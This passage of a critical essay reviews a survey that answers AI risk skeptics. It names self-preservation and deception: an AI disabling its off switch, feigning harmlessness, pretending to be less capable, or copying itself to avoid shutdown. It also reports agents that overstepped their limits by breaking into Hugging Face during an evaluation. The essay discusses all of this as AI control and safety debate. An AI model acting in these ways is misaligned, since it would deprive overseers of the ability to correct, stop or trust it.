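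Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also apply the new term to the opposite error, the belief that AI *will* be like us. One skeptic, writing in *Quillette*, expects people to make AI obedient, as they bred dogs to serve. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy ask sarcastically whether no dog or person from a good home has ever been dangerous. In the part on faith, they respond similarly to a writer who notes that children don't usually kill their parents. The new term doesn't really fit these cases, because expecting a machine to feel grateful or loyal is ordinary anthropomorphism. It attributes human qualities to AI, whereas Braga and Logan deny that AI has them.

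Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sometimes make this second mistake themselves. They cite humans' efforts to improve themselves as evidence that intelligent machines would do the same. They also argue that an AI unlike us would be more dangerous because nobody could predict it, and that an AI like us would be dangerous because humans are. Either could be true of a particular system. But if an AI is always more dangerous for being like us and always more dangerous for being different, nothing we learn about its mind could reassure us.

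### Tools, off switches and tests

Verdicchio calls AI systems "artefacts built by human beings for very specific purposes", so he holds the people who build them responsible. He and Johnson discuss a case in which Aibo, Sony's robot dog, gallops to save battery power and accidentally hurts a child. They say its designers should have programmed it to avoid obstacles. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that the words "should have" imply that designers can overlook things, and that a more powerful machine might do much more harm before anyone corrected the oversight. They also reply, rightly, that people and machines can both be dangerous, since a person can misuse a tool and the tool can also fail.

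In his earlier paper, Yampolskiy responded to the suggestion that AI could remain a tool, like GPS navigation. He said the line between tools and agents is fuzzy and will shift as tools gain abilities. Today's coding agents support his point, because the same model can suggest a line of code for a programmer to check or spend a day changing a program on its own.

Shermer quotes Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who expected humans to notice if such a system misbehaved and turn the computers off. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply with Omohundro's argument that a machine with a goal has a reason to disable its off switch. They add the journalist Kelsey Piper's point that a machine expecting to be shut down might act harmless or pretend to be less clever than it is. It might also have copied itself elsewhere.

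These are good reasons to doubt that an off switch is enough, but they don't justify Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's claim that shutdown is "likely an impossibility". Cutting the power stops any computer, if somebody does it in time and no copy is running elsewhere. Much therefore depends on whether Schmidt was right that people would notice.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, didn't take the horror stories seriously, because he expected anyone who deployed AI widely to test it thoroughly first. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that some faults appear only in real use, as with self-driving cars, and that companies are in a hurry to sell. There is now evidence on both sides. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes the kind of caution Minsky expected. It says OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1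 Astra, which its safety chief said had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. But testing before release can't protect the public if the test itself gets out of control. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that July.

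### Will people notice in time?

In 2019, Shah gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy report this as a 90% likelihood of "things going well", but his estimate covered only one kind of catastrophe. Shah was optimistic only by the standards of alignment researchers, and suspected that the general public might find him pessimistic.

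His main reason was that AI would probably improve gradually. Systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically, and researchers would fix the underlying problem instead of patching over it. His example was the large amount of research on fairness that followed the discovery of unfair algorithms. He agreed that extinction would almost certainly involve deception, because people would switch off a machine that took no account of them. But he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an AI deceiving people in a less serious case first.

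Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mostly assert the opposite of what Shah expects. They say that his expectation is "not necessarily true", that it is prudent to prepare for the worst, and that an advanced system would probably deceive people in ways they couldn't easily detect. Their one comparison is to cybersecurity, which they say nobody ever completely solves. None of this shows that small failures won't come first, or that researchers will ignore them. Shah's optimism depended on AI not going from below human level to far above it within a week. If it did, he put the chance of doom at around 70%, perhaps more. To answer him, they needed to show that such a jump is likely, but they admit that nobody knows how fast takeoff will be.

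Shah called his second reason, that stronger systems would be easier to interpret, "a lot sketchier" and partly raw intuition. A system trained on a narrow task can rely on odd features of its data that no human would use. Shah expected a system trained on many different tasks to learn features that are useful everywhere, such as objects, causes and deception. Researchers might then find a part of the network that responds when one person in a conversation is trying to deceive another.

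In reply, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite "well-known" impossibility results, referring to Yampolskiy's 2020 paper *On Controllability of AI*, and say that any explanation of a sufficiently complex system would be insufficient "by definition". They don't address his reason for expecting shared features, and an incomplete explanation can still be useful. A doctor can't explain everything that happens in a patient's body but can often find out what is wrong.

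Later evidence supports Shah more on correction than on ease of oversight. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, so people may be able to get a lot of help fixing faults they can measure. But Shah's argument also requires people to find the faults, and in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. That counts against any general hope that more capable systems will be easier to supervise, though it doesn't refute his idea about shared features, which concerned the inside of the network. The Hugging Face break-in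 fits his picture of a serious failure that comes well before extinction, but a better test of his optimism will be whether developers fix its causes or only patch the symptoms.

### If control is impossible

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis objects that alignment assumes humans can anticipate the motives of a creature "trillions of trillions of times above human mental capacities". He adds that developers might have to switch such a machine on to find out how it behaves, by which time it could be too late to undo the decision. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that "throwing our hands up prematurely" is a poor plan and that uncontrollability is a problem "to be resolved, not resigned to".

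The survey relies on Yampolskiy's impossibility results to answer Shah, then tells de Garis not to give up. This is awkward for Yampolskiy, who argued in *On Controllability of AI* that people cannot fully control advanced AI and made the case at greater length in a 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. By the definition in his 2021 paper, he is something of an "AI safety skeptic" himself. He was more cautious in that paper, where he called it an open question whether the control problem can be solved and added that "not trying is the first step towards failure".

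Yampolskiy can doubt that control is possible and still disagree with de Garis about what to do. According to the 2021 paper, de Garis thinks humanity should make room for superintelligent beings. Someone who doubts they can be controlled but wants humanity to survive has a strong reason not to build them. Safety research would still be worthwhile, because it could limit the harm from weaker systems and help find out whether the pessimists are right. But Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy never give this answer to de Garis. They mention a moratorium on AI development only in parentheses, in a reply to someone else.

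## Is sorting skeptics by their mistakes a sound method?

Skeptics have used the same method against people who worry about AI. Brooks built his 2017 essay around seven ways of thinking that he believes lead to bad predictions, including one he calls "exponentialism". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy take exponential change for granted and count the failure to grasp it among the skeptics' mistakes. Only evidence about how fast AI is improving could show who is right.

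Grouping arguments by their mistake does help when the mistake is in the reasoning. Under "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry", Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy collect skeptics who say that nobody understands consciousness, morality, or the route from current methods to AGI, so nobody needs to prepare. These skeptics all treat ignorance as a reason for reassurance, but not knowing how a machine will behave is no evidence that it will behave well. That reply works against all of their arguments, and readers can also use it against arguments the survey doesn't mention.

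A logician can often spot a fallacy without knowing the facts, but calling a claim of impossibility an illusion, as in the heading "'Something' Is Impossible Illusion", requires knowing what is possible. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy aim in their introduction to "uncover the many shortcomings" of skeptical arguments, and they make even partial concessions to only a few skeptics. They also hope to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later write that they cannot in good faith comment on whether a skeptic has a hidden agenda.

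### One question under five headings

Some skeptics doubt that an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2017 that intelligence depends on its surroundings and that exponential progress runs into "exponential friction". The economist Bryan Caplan observed that smart creatures don't tend to make themselves smarter, and expected each round of improvement to bring less than the one before. Robin Hanson, another economist, argued that a project can't outgrow the world unless it can innovate faster than the world does.

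Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy put Chollet under human control, Caplan under negative anthropocentrism and Hanson under "Miscellaneous". They put Ted Chiang's doubts about self-improving machines under impossibility, negative anthropocentrism and history. These are different reasons for doubting the same thing, and an answer to one may not work against another. Caplan doubts that a machine would gain much from improving itself, while Hanson's argument would apply even if it gained a good deal. But Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy give much the same replies throughout, that technology is advancing exponentially and that machines lack the limits of living things. Because these replies are so far apart in the paper, readers can easily miss that they mostly assert what Chollet, Caplan and Hanson dispute.

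Sorting the arguments by the claim in dispute would help, and Brooks comes closer to doing this. Before discussing the seven mistakes, he describes four predictions: AGI, a runaway "Singularity", machines with misaligned values, and machines that actively hate us. He then marks which predictions each mistake distorts, so a reader can accept his criticism of one prediction and reject his criticism of another. He is no more polite than the survey, since he calls the whole discussion "hysteria" and compares belief in the Singularity to religion.

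The survey's headings can also hide agreement. Brooks thinks it is "a vain hope" to prove mathematically that an AI shares human goals, but he isn't worried, because people lived with horses for thousands of years without "a single theorem" about them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mention his comparison with horses only in passing, next to Peter Bentley's cattle and pets, as an argument that AI will be controllable because animals were. But Yampolskiy, like Brooks, had argued in 2021 that proof of safety is close to impossible. They disagree about whether people can safely manage without such proof, which would have been more interesting to discuss.

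Some newer objections don't fit any of the headings well. One appears in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (February 2024), which is listed on a topic page of skeptical posts on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed. The post disputes the argument that a trained AI will probably end up with a bad goal because far more possible goals would be bad for humans than good. It argues that training doesn't pick goals at random, so the number of bad goals is little evidence of which one an AI will get. Someone can make this objection while believing that superintelligence is possible, close and very hard to switch off.

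### Who gets counted, and in whose words

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy collect arguments that might make someone less worried, whatever the speaker believes overall. Six parts of the survey include remarks by Rohin Shah, who was working on AI safety when he gave the interview it cites. The survey also includes Hugo de Garis, who expects superintelligent machines to dominate humanity. Collecting such arguments is reasonable, but it makes the survey a poor guide to what skeptics as a group think.

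In a systematic review, researchers normally report where they searched, which terms they used and why they left things out, so that others can repeat the search. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy report none of this. Although they counted nothing, they call the off-switch argument "very common" and say what "most people in this camp" believe about the probability of superintelligence. Those may be fair impressions.

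Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also take some skeptical objections from people who reject those objections. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a well-known skeptical talk on superintelligence in 2016. They list the talk in their bibliography, but often draw on Matthew Graves's reply to it instead. They take several other objections from a paper by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who states each one in a line or two before answering it. Critics can summarise their opponents fairly, but a skeptic would probably have explained the reasons for each objection at greater length.

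Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's quotations from the early part of Brooks's essay are accurate, but one is easy to credit to the wrong person. "Nothing in the universe is without limit" appears in a paragraph that opens with Kevin Kelly, and only the reference number shows that the words are Brooks's. "The Myth of AI", a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, presents a similar problem. The bibliography names only Lanier, but they cite the conversation for remarks by Kelly, Russell and the physicist Lee Smolin. Edge, which published it, says it drew commentaries from other people, so the attributions may well be right and the entry merely incomplete. But when the survey quotes that page without naming the speaker, as it does for a joke about smashing the chess computer Deep Blue with a hammer, readers can't tell whose words they are.

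### Replies that fit any evidence

Brooks asks readers to imagine handing Isaac Newton an iPhone. Newton would see it glow, play music and do arithmetic, and because he couldn't explain any of this, he would have no idea what it *couldn't* do. He might not realise it needed charging, and might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people reason about AGI the same way. When he doubts its powers, they tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, which he calls "a faith-based argument, not a scientific argument".

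Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote this warning in a footnote, but they sometimes argue in the way Brooks describes. After giving sensible examples of what an AI without a body could do online, they add that "we cannot even accurately predict how it will outsmart us". No skeptic could answer that claim, because it doesn't describe anything the machine would do.

Elsewhere they draw the same conclusion from opposite facts. They treat AI's blunders as evidence that it is unpredictable, and its successes as evidence that it is advancing too fast. They think a superhuman AI could be catastrophic with full autonomy or none. They write that comparison with human behaviour often "raises risk, irrespective of whether the entity is closer or further away".

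Evidence can't work like that. Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance, and thinks next year's systems are equally likely to blunder or to run smoothly. If blunders would raise the estimate to 25%, then smooth running has to lower it to 15%, because the two results must average 20%:

0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 15% = 20%

Someone who would raise their estimate to 25% in either case should have started at 25%. The pattern is harmless if the conclusion is only that some safety work is worthwhile, since people can sensibly insure a house whether they expect a wet winter or a dry one. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy often conclude no more than that, but the remark about human behaviour goes further.

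### Who is qualified to judge?

Under "Gatekeeping, Ad Hominem, Authority Bias", Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer skeptics who attack the people warning about AI risk, for example by complaining that many safety researchers don't write code. They reply that nobody has to work in a laboratory to understand that a biological weapon could start a pandemic. This is a good answer about consequences, but a programmer may still know more about whether a particular kind of system would behave dangerously.

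Bentley says the opinions that matter are those of the engineers who build and test AI. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer by citing Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), which is about people who judge questions outside their own field. These trespassers tend to be overconfident because they assume that what works in their own field will work elsewhere. So an AI researcher with a view on safety should ask safety experts to assess it, and become more or less confident depending on what they say.

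By the same reasoning, safety researchers should consult economists before predicting that AI will affect every occupation, but the advice is only for AI researchers. A footnote raises a harder problem with the example of astrology, which may have experts even though people dispute whether the subject is valid. Some skeptics have similar doubts about research on superintelligence. They may be wrong, but asking safety experts to settle the matter assumes that they are wrong.

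Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy often appeal to authority themselves, but in effect they defer only to experts who are worried and treat the others as mistaken. They say that some of the most qualified people are the most concerned, which is a fair reply to anyone who claims that only ignorant people worry. But they also cite a 2017 poll of machine learning researchers as showing a "statistical underestimation" of catastrophic risk. A poll of researchers' estimates can't show that those estimates are too low.

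The survey is also inconsistent about personal attacks. The blogger Eray Özkural accused the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of producing "pseudo-intellectual nonsense" to make money. The survey reasonably replies that people looking for easy money would be unlikely to choose an obscure subject and study it for years. But the same part quotes Olle Häggström's explanation of why Bentley tells people not to fear AI: "He is simply offended!" Häggström goes on to give a proper argument about autonomous weapons, but his remark is a guess about Bentley's motives, and the survey objects when skeptics make such guesses.

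### The leftovers

The "Miscellaneous" part is subtitled "Other Perspectives, Poorly-Formed Arguments, Clueless". That description fits some of the contents, but the part also includes Shah's 2018 essay on whether coherent behaviour implies goals, which challenges an important step in the paperclip argument.

Another objection in this part is that arguments for AI risk sometimes change the meaning of a word partway through. Someone might say that a capable AI is intelligent, because it solves problems, and that intelligent beings have ambitions, because people do. The first "intelligent" means good at solving problems, while the second means something more like having a human mind, so it doesn't follow that a capable AI has ambitions. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy admit that this happens in "low-grade futurism", but say that informal language doesn't undermine the arguments. That may be true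 of vague language, but changing a word's meaning partway through an argument does undermine it.

The survey responds more convincingly to people who fear that talk of danger will frighten the public and bring on another "AI winter", a period when funding falls sharply. It argues that if companies advertise only the benefits, the first serious accident will do much more damage to public trust.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy promise parallels with skepticism elsewhere in science in their abstract, but they draw only a few, several of them in this part. They mention hostility to genetically modified crops, companies that obscured the dangers of climate change, and the "giggle factor" scientists faced when warning about unlikely disasters. They give each a sentence or so, mostly about how to warn people or set rules. To make a real comparison, they would need to examine what evidence settled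 the earlier disputes. Climate skeptics had to contend with long temperature records, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say that scientists can measure and predict climate change more confidently than AI risk. By this comparison, AI skeptics have more excuse for doubt than climate skeptics had.

### Would education change their minds?

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say they constantly argue that people take AI risk more seriously the more they learn about it. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives this some support. Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety concepts, their objections and their reactions to safety arguments. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with these concepts. Although 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had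 heard of instrumental convergence.

But worry may also lead people to read about safety. Philip Trammell described this problem in a 2019 essay, *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?* People who find the first argument unconvincing usually stop there, so only those it persuaded hear the deeper ones. Suppose a case for AI risk has ten steps, and at each step 90% of the remaining readers accept the argument and the other 10% give up. Only about 35% get to the end (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). The other 65% are skeptics, yet nine out of ten people who considered any one skeptic's objection thought it was wrong. The believers at the end will feel very secure, even though most of the people who started didn't agree with them.

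Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe Trammell's argument correctly, then suggest that it may explain why "exceptionally poor" skeptical arguments appear in public. The argument should also make believers in AI risk less confident.

A better test would have skeptics keep studying and discussing the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The concerned participants were experts in the subject, while most of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

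| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Eighty hours of education, far more than most skeptics will ever get, moved the skeptics in this study by 0.02 percentage points. The groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring them together, but they expected one of the best to close only about one point of the 20-point gap. The study had 22 hand-picked participants, so it can't rule out that education sometimes works, but it does show that well-informed people can remain far apart.

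The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Many of these skeptics evidently took the danger seriously but expected it to come later. If Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classified them under "Crux of Time Illusion", they would have to explain why expecting the danger later is an illusion.

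The survey seems to have found most of its audience among people already interested in AI risk, such as PauseAI and the London Futurists. LessWrong's topic page on AI risk skepticism doesn't list it, but that is only weak evidence of neglect because the page collects forum posts.

### Rebuilding the arguments

Torben Swoboda and colleagues took a different approach in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They carefully reconstructed three arguments that critics make in the popular media before assessing them. The first is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The second is that the danger comes from human failings, and the third relies on people having many chances to step in before a catastrophe.

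All three are in the survey, but in pieces. The argument from human failings, for example, appears there as a string of quotations about tools, programmers and powerful people. Set out in steps, it might go like this:

1. Every AI disaster would depend on people choosing to build and use the system.
2. People should therefore concentrate on those choices.
3. So it is a mistake to worry about what the AI itself might do.

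The first step is plausible, and a skeptic could defend the second. The third doesn't follow, because people need to know what an AI might do before they choose to build it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy similarly say that dangerous people and dangerous machines are "not mutually exclusive". Separating the steps still lets a skeptic see exactly where the disagreement lies and try to repair the argument.

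This takes a lot of space, and Swoboda and colleagues cover only three arguments, while the survey covers dozens. They also leave out more technical objections, such as Shah's, because they chose arguments from the popular media. The survey is more useful for finding out what skeptics have said, as long as the reader goes back to the originals before deciding whether the skeptics were wrong.
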